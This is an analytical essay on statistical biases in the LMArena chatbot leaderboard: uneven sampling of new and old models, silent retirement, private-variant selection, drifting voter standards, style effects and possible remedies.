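Anthropic's newer model got battles at almost ten times the rate of its older one. GPT-4.5 reached its peak one day after the date in its version name. Within a company, older models were therefore getting fewer battles than new ones, the reverse of what preferential attachment predicts.

Being new did not guarantee that a model appeared often. On 19 March 2025, OLMo 2 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute, appeared in 5 of the 151 battles that the script collected (3.3%), while an unreleased Meta model labelled "gaia" appeared in 27 (17.9%). Gemma 3, an open model about as new as OLMo 2, had reached 10.6% of battles six days earlier.

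LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it gives the best models extra battles "regardless of provider" to improve the user experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. A rule that favours top models would therefore favour large companies even if the site ignored who made each model. The auditors' figures can't settle whether that is the whole explanation. Settling it would require comparing models that have similar scores and listing dates but come from different companies.

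The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that OpenAI received 20.4% of all data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about which models count as open, since the audit's two open categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

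Proprietary models, which only their developers can run, received the remaining 61.4% of the data. The average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average fully open one. These gaps are much smaller than the gaps in peak sampling rates.

### Models that stop receiving battles

An older model also loses votes when Arena retires it from battles. Under the policy in force during the audit, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three companies offered strictly better models at the same or a lower price. The auditors found this hard to check because the "and/or" left it unclear whether one condition was enough. It was also unclear which price counted, since many models were free to use on the site.

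*The Leaderboard Illusion* counts a model as retired if it averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. By that standard, Arena had retired 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. The paper describes all 205 as silently retired, but its breakdown by licence type implies that only about 170 of them, still most of the leaderboard, were missing from the official list.

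Nearly 90% of open models had stopped receiving battles, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The auditors suggest that new and top-ten models received so many battles that few remained for the rest. Private variants left even fewer because Arena treated them as new models too.

Arena accepted part of this criticism and promised to mark retired models clearly. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* says that a public list records models retired from 15 June 2025 onwards. Arena's current policy no longer sets a minimum number of votes. It gives three examples of grounds for retirement: the public can no longer use the model, its series has a newer version, or several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models. The list may still omit models that Arena almost never selects but has not formally retired, and these made up most of the auditors' count.

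### Choosing the best of several private variants

Private testing can give a new model an advantage over an old one. The developer submits several variants, sees how each scores, and releases the one it likes best. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. In early 2025, the auditors' script found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. According to the abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then released one model, which entered the leaderboard in second place.

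If a developer submits ten identical copies of a model and each receives 1,000 votes, their scores will differ slightly by luck, with a standard error of about 11 points. The highest of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the developer can expect to gain about 17 points without improving the model. The table gives the expected gain for other cases. It is an original calculation that assumes independent votes, evenly matched opponents and no ties.

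| Identical variants | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

In March 2025, the auditors submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the live site without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

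LMArena correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Each interval extended about 21 points either side of the score, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the auditors' argument holds even if the difference is noise, because a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from it.

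The two sides also roughly agree on the size of this benefit. LMArena estimates about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The audit's formula gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with the same number of votes, but it uses an approximation that is too high for numbers this small. The exact calculation gives 14, and allowing for ties, which make scores less noisy, would lower that to 11 or 12.

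### When the variants really differ

Developers normally test variants that differ from each other, so choosing the best can raise the score much more. In the auditors' simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena criticised an earlier claim of more than 100 points because the auditors had chosen how much the variants differed. The same objection applies to the 50-point figure, since outsiders don't know how much real variants differ. In the one example the auditors offer, two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

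Much of the gain may be deserved, however. Suppose 50 variants receive 3,000 votes each and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest measured score will be about 47 points above the variants' average. About 43 of those points come from finding a better variant, and only 4 come from luck. The 43 points reflect quality if quality means what voters prefer. LMArena similarly says that a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

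The system's fairness therefore depends on who can use it. A company that tests 50 variants can find its best one, which a company with a single entry has to guess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports no private variants from academic labs, which led the auditors to believe that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But the auditors say Cohere had never tested privately before their experiment. The two sides still disagree about how well other developers understood the rules before then.

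A developer can also tune a variant for the voters and release a different one. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the same statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena published more than 2,000 of that model's battles and promised to add the publicly downloadable version. For models listed before their official release, Arena now requires written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical, and it removes the model if they differ.

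### Fresh votes and preliminary scores

The part of a score that comes from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model is 17 points too high after its first 1,000 votes, it will be about 8 points too high at 2,000 votes, about 6 at 3,000, and under 2 at 10,000. An older model that went through the same selection will already have lost most of its lucky points. So selection tends to put the newer of two equally good models ahead for a while, and a few points can decide first place.

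LMArena promised in its reply that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release. Under a broader rule introduced in September 2025, Arena labels a score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, however many variants the developer tried. Arena removes the label after "enough" fresh votes, but does not specify how many.

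The label warns readers but does not correct the score. A more direct remedy would be to count only votes cast after those the developer used to choose the model. Arena has recalculated scores from later votes at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on four specialised leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason.

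### Training on earlier battles

Developers can train new models on prompts and votes that did not exist when older models came out. To estimate how much this might help, the auditors trained three versions of a small Cohere model. All three had the same amount of training, but 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena battles.

They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena selected from its users' conversations. GPT-4o judged the answers. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

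| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge fell slightly, so the extra data seems to have taught the model to handle Arena's kind of prompt. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show what would happen on the real leaderboard. The auditors point out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one trained on data that closely resembles it.

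The gain on Arena itself could therefore be much smaller. It could also be larger, since the auditors did not try to find the best training settings and believe that some companies have five to ten times as much data as they used. Nobody has published a version of this experiment with human voters.

Companies do not have equal access to this data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt the site sends to the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a policy under which a developer could request only 20% of the data from its model's battles if another company ran the model. Testing more variants also brings in more prompts. When the auditors went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

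Together, these rules could create a rich-get-richer process among companies. A company with leading models gets extra battles, the battles supply training data, and the data may help its next model lead. The first two steps follow from Arena's rules, while the evidence for the third comes from the ArenaHard experiment. The process benefits a company's next model, not the old ones that earned the extra battles. It also wouldn't make the ranking wrong in the sense used here, as long as voters prefer the new model's answers.

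### Old scores and new prompts

When Arena retires a model, the model's old votes can stay in the calculation while users' prompts keep changing. In the audited vote data, Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Non-English prompts overall rose from 23.9% to 43.5% by January 2025. If a retired model was good at Russian, few of its votes would have reflected that.

The auditors demonstrated the problem with a simulation of four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Most prompts were Task 1 in the first 1,000 battles and Task 2 in the next 1,000. D was poor at Task 1 but much better at Task 2. B, for example, had a 90% chance of beating D on Task 1 and a 20% chance on Task 2. The auditors ran the simulation once with all four models throughout, and once with D retired halfway through.

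A simplified version shows how the order changes. It uses the auditors' win probabilities but assumes that the first half is all Task 1 and the second half all Task 2. Every pair has equal weight, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Model | Win share if all four stay | Win share if D retires halfway |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5% | 54.2% |
| B | 55.8% | 67.5% |
| C | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| D | 45.0% | 26.7% |

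D drops to last place because, once retired, it never receives the prompts that suit it. B and C rise because they avoid the losses they would have had against D on Task 2. A loses first place to B because it misses out on wins against D, which it would have beaten even more often on Task 2 than on Task 1. The auditors' full simulation moved all four models in the same directions.

Reweighting can't correct this, because D has no votes on later prompts. Stale votes can make an old model's rank too high or too low, depending on what it was good at. If D had been good at Task 1 and poor at Task 2, early retirement would have kept its score from falling.

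The auditors chose win probabilities that probably vary far more between tasks than those of real models do. Chen and colleagues studied pairs of frozen models, whose versions do not change, and found that the stronger model's share of decisive votes had no trend during 2024, even though voters became harder to satisfy. This suggests that old comparisons became outdated slowly, at least on average. But the average could have stayed flat because the older model gained in some pairs and lost in others, and the study covers only models that were still in battles.

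*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates 2,000 battles among seven models. The ranking matched the models' true strengths when any two could meet, but put the four weakest in the wrong order when each model could meet only a few of the others. Retiring many models could leave a real leaderboard with similarly few battles linking old and new models. The paper does not show that this happened on Arena, where battles against retired models still provide some of those links.

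### Changes since the audit

Arena has adopted some of the auditors' recommendations:

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Arena gives the results to the developer privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as capacity allows |
| Publish a full list of retired models | A public list exists |
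| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | The policy has no such rule |
| Choose pairs by active sampling | Sampling is typically uniform, with adjustments |

LMArena and the auditors disagree about private scores mainly on principle. LMArena says it has always published results only for models that the public can use, which spares readers a list of models they can't try. The auditors argue that a published score means little if readers don't know how many other variants the developer tested first.

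Arena could settle some of the factual disputes by publishing each model's daily sampling rate and the number of variants behind each release. No outside audit seems to have measured the sampling rates since early 2025, so the figures of 3.3% and 34% predate the site's public retirement list, preliminary labels and current sampling policy.

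## Whether votes are independent readings of quality

The standard errors given so far assume that each vote is an independent and unbiased reading of a model's quality. If that were true, an arena could make a score arbitrarily accurate by collecting more votes.

Real votes often depend on each other, for instance because one person cast many of them or many users asked the same question. A thousand such votes carry less information than a thousand independent ones, though the score still approaches the model's true quality as votes come in. Votes can also share an error. If voters like long answers whatever they contain, every vote on a long-winded model is biased in its favor, and collecting more votes makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

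The design effect is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an estimate. With a design effect of 1.71, a figure that comes from Arena's 2024 vote log, 1,000 votes are worth about 585 independent ones (1,000 / 1.71). A shared error combines with the standard error like this:

total error = √(standard error² + shared error²)

The table applies both to a model facing evenly matched opponents. All figures are in score points.

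| Votes | Standard error, independent votes | With a design effect of 1.71 | Total error with a shared error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10.6 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 10.1 |

The two problems look similar at 1,000 votes, but at 100,000 votes dependence hardly matters and the shared error makes up nearly all of the total error.

Because scores are relative, an error shared across votes changes the ranking only if it differs between models. An error that depends on when a model joined is an age bias, and more votes will not remove it.

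### Busy voters and busy weeks

In the Arena log that Chen and colleagues analysed, each voter has a code derived from their network address. People who share an office network can therefore look like one voter, and someone who votes from home and from work can look like two. The most active 1% of codes account for 22% of the votes in the study, or roughly 55 to 70 votes each. The others average about 2.5.

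This concentration probably does less harm than one might expect. If 50 models are in rotation, someone who votes 60 times will see each model only two or three times, so one person's tastes have little influence on any model's score. They could matter more in a small arena with few models.

Votes from the same week also tend to resemble each other. Chen and colleagues estimated how quickly voters were becoming harsher. The standard error of that trend was 0.07 percentage points a month when they allowed only for links between votes on the same pair of models. It rose to 0.18, a more than sixfold increase in variance, when they also allowed for shocks affecting everyone in a given week, such as a news event or a fault on the site.

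These figures describe a trend in voters' harshness, not the error in a model's score. Scores should be steadier than harshness, since a week of strict voters affects both models in a battle. But a week of many questions about the same news story could still favour some models.

Weekly changes in the mix of users and questions would affect newcomers most. Suppose these changes shift a model's score by about 10 points from one week to the next. A newcomer that collects 1,000 votes in one week has a total error of 14.9 points, and more votes that week would not remove the 10-point part. If the votes were spread over ten weeks, the weekly shifts would partly cancel and the total error would be about 11.4 points. An old model with a year of votes has almost no error of this kind. The newcomer's published interval would be too narrow, but its score would be equally likely to be too high or too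 low.

### Repeated prompts

Many users send prompts that others have already sent. The 2025 audit of Arena examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing exact and near duplicates within each month eliminated about 20% of the prompts on average, and 26.5% in March 2025. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

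If a model always fails a popular riddle, each repetition of the riddle adds another loss but little new information. Repeats reduce the information in the votes more when they are concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose that 1,000 votes contain 800 different prompts and that a repeated prompt always gives the same result. If 200 of the prompts appear twice, the votes carry as much information as about 714 independent votes. If a single prompt accounts for 201 of the votes, they carry only as much as about 24.

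In practice a repeated prompt does not always give the same result, because opponents differ and models vary their answers. Still, it makes sense to limit votes on the most repeated prompts. In the example, keeping only 10 of the 201 votes on the repeated prompt would raise the value of the whole set from 24 independent votes to about 728.

According to *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), Arena's official analysis notebook removes some of the votes on the most repeated 0.1% of prompts. This reduces the August 2024 log from 1,799,991 votes to 1,670,250.

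Another remedy is to treat all judgments of the same prompt as related when calculating intervals. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI models that judge pairs of answers. In its simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.4% to 95.2% of the time.

### How far results stray from the formula

The design effect of 1.71 comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), which fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the 2024 log and compared actual wins for each pair of models with the number the scores predict. If votes were independent and the Bradley–Terry formula correct, the squared differences would on average equal the variance expected from chance, giving a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.71 in the 2024 log and 1.13 in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

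A ratio above 1 can mean that votes depend on each other or that the formula is wrong for some pairs. The number of votes per pair can help distinguish these explanations, because chance differences shrink as votes accumulate and errors in the formula do not. The 2024 analysis had about 430 decisive votes per pair and the 2025 one about 90. If the whole excess in 2024 came from formula errors of constant size, the ratio in 2025 should be about 1.15, close to the actual 1.13.

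This calculation is rough, and anything else that affects all of a pair's votes together would give a similar pattern, but it suggests that much of the 1.71 is misfit. If so, 1,000 votes are worth more than 585, but some of the remaining error will not shrink as the site collects more votes on the same pairs.

### Voters became harder to satisfy

Chen and colleagues tested whether voters change over time. They selected 33 model versions that companies publish as fixed and 73 models with fixed, downloadable weights, and left out 23 names that could point to a changing model. This gave them 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of these models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They compared votes on the same pair at different times, so any change in the results had to come from the voters, the prompts or the site.

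The share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Neither harder prompts nor changes to the site's interface explained the rise. It was still 1.57 points a month after controls for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts. The log has no prompt text, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical prompts.

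A change in who was voting contributed to the rise but was not its main cause. Among 24,508 identifiers whose votes spanned at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though with a wide margin of error. New voters were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived.

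Voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests that their expectations of AI changed gradually. Chen and colleagues could not observe which other AI systems people used, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The rise in rejection rates would cause a large age bias on a leaderboard that ranked models by how rarely users reject their answers and kept all old votes. At 1.71 points a month, a model judged a year earlier would have a rejection rate about 21 points lower than an identical model judged now. The site could correct this by continuing to collect votes on a few frozen models. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend for 18 frozen models fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

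### What this means for old models' scores

Choosing the better of two answers doesn't require a fixed standard, so stricter voters may still choose the same winner, as they did in 2024. The stronger model in a pair won about two-thirds of decisive votes that year, and its share changed by 0.00 percentage points a month. Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the log, the 95% interval for the total change is ±1.9 percentage points, equivalent to about 15 score points either way.

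The stable share is evidence against the idea that early models owe their scores to easily pleased voters. But half of the votes came from pairs of models whose battles spanned about two months or less, so the study provides little evidence about changes over several years.

The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. In the first months of the study, it fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December 2023 onward it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. If the share in a pair falls from 71.5% to 66.5%, the gap between the two models shrinks by about 40 score points. Votes from the site's first weeks therefore seem to exaggerate the gaps between the earliest models, compared with how later voters would have judged them.

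Few people voted in those months, and they judged only a small set of early models. The fall might mean that voters became less attentive, or that the stronger models got worse even though their version names stayed the same. It does not consistently favor or penalize early models, since exaggerated gaps help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones.

Stricter voters can also affect scores through votes that have no winner. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each model, like a tie. Suppose the stronger model keeps winning two-thirds of decisive votes, but the share of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it fell in 2024. Its fitted lead then shrinks from 83 to 66 points, although voters' preferences between the two models have not changed.

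This mostly affects old models that are still matched against each other. "Both are bad" votes made up about the same share of all battles in August 2024 (20.6%) as in May 2023 (19.4%), because better new models offset the stricter standards. An arena could also leave these votes out when fitting scores, as Moondra and colleagues do.

### Votes between close relatives

A newcomer is often an updated version of a model already on the site, and voters judge such pairs differently. Bakshi and colleagues sorted pairs of models by how closely they are related. They then estimated how one-sided the votes between them are, compared with what the scores predict:

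log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A value above 1 means the better model wins more often than its score implies. The estimates leave out ties.

| Relation between the two models | k, 2024 log | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.17 |

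For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes. Their results against other models imply only 60.3%. Each 2025 estimate is uncertain because that data set is much smaller, but together the estimates also differ from what the standard formula predicts.

One explanation is that closely related models share most of their strengths and quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Another is that voters disagree about features that related models share, which would make comparisons with unrelated models less predictable. The votes are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Related models also tie more often, and k for versions falls to 1.19 when ties count as half-wins.

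Launch timing could have produced a similar pattern, because Arena samples new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors. To check this, Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week, and k for versions was 1.36. When they dropped each model's first four weeks, it rose to 1.64. Pairs of unrelated models that joined within 14 days of each other had a k of 0.99, so votes between newcomers were no more one-sided than usual. These checks rule out launch timing as the cause, but they do not test whether voters favour a model because it is new.

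The effect can move a newcomer's score in either direction. If a new version is truly 20 points better than the old one, its measured lead in battles between the two will be about 27 points, however many battles are held. A version that is 20 points worse will likewise appear 27 points worse. A site that tested newcomers mainly against their predecessors would therefore exaggerate both improvements and declines.

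Relatedness between models has little influence on the Arena ranking, since about 89% of the votes in the 2024 analysis were between unrelated models. Correcting for it changed scores by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and no model moved more than three places.

### Style and screen position

Voters also respond to how an answer looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed after LMSYS controlled for length and formatting. LMSYS had wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low compared with users' anecdotal experience. According to Arena, the first version of the control covered the length of the answer and the number of headers, bold passages and lists.

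Each feature gets its own coefficient in the Bradley–Terry calculation, just as the same-organisation advantage does. Suppose a model's answers are usually one standard deviation longer than its opponents', and that this difference is worth 20 points. Without a control for length, the model's score includes those 20 points, and extra votes will not remove them.

Scale AI makes similar corrections in its arena, controlling for length, formatting and loading time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the approach to Compar:IA, a French arena, and also controls for the variety of words in each answer. The coefficients only measure associations. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and controlling for length would then remove some real quality from the scores.

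Voters' taste for lists is part of quality if quality means what voters prefer, but it is a source of error for a reader looking for correct answers. That error probably favours newer models, because their developers have had more time to learn what voters like. Arena has remarked that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and has introduced a control for sentiment.

Randomly assigning sides nearly cancels a mild preference for one side of the screen, as in the earlier 50-point example, but a strong preference still makes votes less responsive to quality. Liu and colleagues studied AI judges, one of which chose the first answer more than 99% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders removes the advantage of being first, but it does not restore the judge's full response to differences in quality. For answers of nearly equal quality, that response is multiplied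 by about 1 − D², where D is the share of choices for the first answer minus the share for the second when the two are equally good.

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8 and keeps only 36% of its sensitivity.

### Voters who want different things

A single score per model also hides disagreement between groups of voters. Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 decisive votes from 2025 and found that most cancel out, with each vote for one model over another matched by a vote the other way. They put the share at 72% in one place and nearly two-thirds in another.

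That many votes can cancel even if all the voters want the same thing and simply ask different questions. If one model wins 65% of its decisive votes against another, the 35% it loses cancel an equal number of wins, so 70% of the votes cancel.

The differences between languages are better evidence. xAI's Grok 4 was among the top five of 52 models overall but came last in votes on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the researchers accepted groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than one per model. They also judged each group's ranking by how well it fitted the votes used to create it, which makes rankings based on small groups look more accurate than they are.

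Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that more votes cannot always reveal such a division. They imagine six models, A to F. In one population, 60% of people rank them from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. In another, people have more varied tastes, but everyone's favourite is A, B or C. They chose these tastes so that every pair of models gets exactly the same result in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is A to F in both.

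Everyone in the second population will find their favourite model among the top three. In the first population, the same three are the models that 40% of people like least. An arena could tell the populations apart by asking each person to compare several pairs, as Haghtalab and colleagues' alternative ranking method requires. Collecting single votes from more people would not help.

When groups of voters prefer different models, a change in the mix of voters creates an age bias. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in 2023 to 15.7% in late 2024. Suppose a model wins 64% of its battles in Russian and half of its battles in other languages. It would score about 1 point above its opponents with the 2023 mix of prompts and about 15 points above them with the later mix. If Arena had retired the model before the change, its score would be about 14 points too low for the later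 mix.

### When a handful of votes decides first place

Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, from one set of Arena votes changes which model ranks first, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). In both votes, the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna 13B in one and StripedHyena Nous 7B in the other. Without those losses, it overtakes the November 2023 preview for first place.

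Unexpected results move scores more than expected ones. For a model with 2,000 votes against mostly even opponents, removing a loss to an opponent rated 400 points lower raises its score by about 0.3 points, while removing a loss to an equal opponent raises it by less than 0.2. Two votes could therefore change the leader only because the two models were less than about a point apart. The standard error was around 8 points, so the models were effectively tied, and they would have been even if every vote were independent.

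Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found similar sensitivity in 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Reversing three carefully chosen votes, or removing five, changed the leader under their method. Changing up to 30 votes at random hardly affected the overall order. Scattered voter mistakes are therefore much less of a threat than the first result suggests, but people who coordinate their votes could shift a close ranking.

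Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted how many changes it took to move a lower-ranked model so far ahead that the two models' intervals no longer overlapped. Across their data sets, this took 13 times as many changes on average as moving it ahead by score alone.

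## What random promotion would change on an arena

On the joke site, promoting an item meant listing it higher. An arena could promote a new model by raising its sampling rate, its place on the public list or its score, and each would affect the ranking differently.

### Extra battles for random newcomers

On the earlier example site, with 100 models and 10,000 battles a day, uniform sampling gives each model 200 battles a day. A new model reaches 1,000 votes in five days, or in one day if sampled at five times that rate.

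The other 99 models share the remaining 19,000 of the day's 20,000 places, so each gets about 192 battles that day instead of 200. Losing eight votes makes no visible difference to a model that already has 50,000. If the site promotes five newcomers at once, the other models each get about 158 battles a day, about a fifth fewer than usual.

Suppose two equally good new models join on the same day, and the site promotes one of them, chosen at random, for a week. The table gives approximate vote counts and the 95% intervals calculated with the earlier standard-error formula.

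| Time since joining | Promoted newcomer | Other newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000 votes, ±21.5 points | 200 votes, ±48 points |
| One week | 7,000 votes, ±8.1 points | 1,400 votes, ±18 points |
| One year | 78,600 votes, ±2.4 points | 73,000 votes, ±2.5 points |

The two models have the same expected score throughout, apart from tiny distortions when samples are very small. Promotion puts the first model on the leaderboard earlier and makes its score more precise, but the advantage in precision is almost gone after a year. Collecting votes this fast also makes the early score depend heavily on one day's prompts.

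Choosing newcomers at random adds little on an arena. A search engine has millions of pages and only a few good positions, so it has to leave most pages out. An arena has far fewer newcomers. Giving 1,000 votes to each of the 13 models that joined Arena's text leaderboard in September 2026 would take about 2% of the example site's monthly capacity, so the site could promote all of them. Random choice is still better than promoting newcomers with good early results, because the extra votes then don't depend on early luck.

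A site can also learn more from each battle by choosing a newcomer's opponents well. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena built into two chat applications. A newcomer first meets the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins most of those battles, it next meets the middle model of the upper half. Otherwise, it meets the middle model of the lower half. The search continues this way until the newcomer meets an equal or fewer than three models remain, which takes about six rounds with 100 models. Afterwards, the site matches models with similar scores and gives priority to those with few comparisons.

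In a simulation with 100 models and 10,000 battles, this matching cut the total variance of the scores by 37% compared with random pairs. Random sampling would need about 59% more battles to reach the same variance. The gain might be smaller on Arena, since the simulated scores covered a range of 1,000 points and random pairs were often badly mismatched. The active-sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues tested on scores fitted to real votes reduced the votes needed by only about 5%.

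### Random models at the top of the list

Moving a random model from 60th place to third on the public list would not bring it more blind battles unless the site gave leaders extra battles and used the displayed rank to identify them. Even then, the extra votes would mainly make its score more precise.

The list would become much less useful. Suppose 100 models have scores spaced three points apart, and random models fill five of the top ten places, as in the main runs of the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. Someone who picks one of the top ten at random would normally get a model ranked between fifth and sixth on average. With promotion, the average rank would fall to 28th and the average score would drop by about 68 points.

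A higher position could still affect votes indirectly. People who see a model near the top might choose it in Arena's direct chats, which would give its maker's models the same-organisation advantage in more battles. If promotion raised a small company's share of direct chats from 2% to 4%, its models would gain about 0.15 points under the assumptions of the earlier direct-chat example, even without Arena's correction.

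Promotion might matter more outside the arena. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that some early groups of users stay with a model because they have built it into their software and habits. A week of random promotion to the top could therefore bring a model lasting customers. The income might help its developer build a better successor, but it would not change how blind voters judge the existing model.

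### A bonus for new models

Adding points to newcomers' scores would change the ranking directly and create an age bias in favour of new models. If every model got 20 extra points for its first 30 days, a model that joined yesterday would rank above an equally good one whose bonus had expired. When its own bonus expired, the newer model would lose 20 points without any change in how people voted.

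Near the top of Arena, the 20-point bonus would lift a new model by about seven places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place. Developers could also keep getting the bonus by releasing a minor update every month.

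A bonus would make sense if newcomers' scores were all too low by a similar, known amount, but the errors described so far go in both directions. A newcomer chosen as the best of many private variants probably starts too high, while one that loses battles after an unlucky start may stay too low. A uniform bonus would make the first error worse and correct the second only by coincidence.

Pinterest's bonus for little-seen items works differently because it affects which items people see. The equivalent on an arena is to sample a model more often, which lets the site collect more evidence about the model without changing its reported quality.

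### Remedies for particular faults

Random promotion in the form of extra battles addresses only a shortage of votes. Other causes of age bias need other remedies:

| Fault | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer has few votes | Sample by uncertainty | Errors that all its votes share |
| Voters or prompts change | Keep frozen reference models in battles | Old votes on models no longer in battles |
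| A retired model's votes are out of date | Test it again | Models that are no longer available |
| A developer releases its luckiest variant | Publish all private results and rank on fresh votes | Unequal opportunities to test variants |

Sampling by uncertainty, as in the active-sampling rule, has the advantages of promotion without a lottery or a fixed promotion period.

Frozen reference models help a site detect changes in voters and prompts. On the example site, five reference models sampled at the ordinary rate would take up 5% of places. Each would collect about 18,000 votes a quarter, enough to detect a change of roughly seven points in its score between quarters. If one fell by 15 points relative to the others, the site would know that voters now valued its strengths less or were asking different questions. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter check that would also hold the questions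 constant, by having voters judge saved answers to the same prompts at different times.

Testing a retired model again gives it votes on current prompts and direct comparisons with newer models. If the example site used a tenth of its battles to pair retired models with current ones, it could give one retired model 1,000 new votes a day. Those votes give more information when the opponents are close to the retired model's own strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that the Bradley–Terry calculation has no finite solution if one group of models wins every battle against another. Even a few wins for a weak old model would fix this.

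The site must also decide what to do with the old votes. Suppose a model has 50,000 old votes, and its score based on 1,000 new votes alone is 30 points lower. Pooling all the votes would lower its score by only about 0.6 points. To rank the model on current prompts, the site would have to give the old votes much less weight or drop them.

Even if the site published every private result, the winner's score would still partly reflect luck, so the site would also have to rank models on fresh votes. Luck similarly helps a developer who publicly lists several copies of one model. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, Hays and colleagues found that adding a single copy raised some models by seven or more places.

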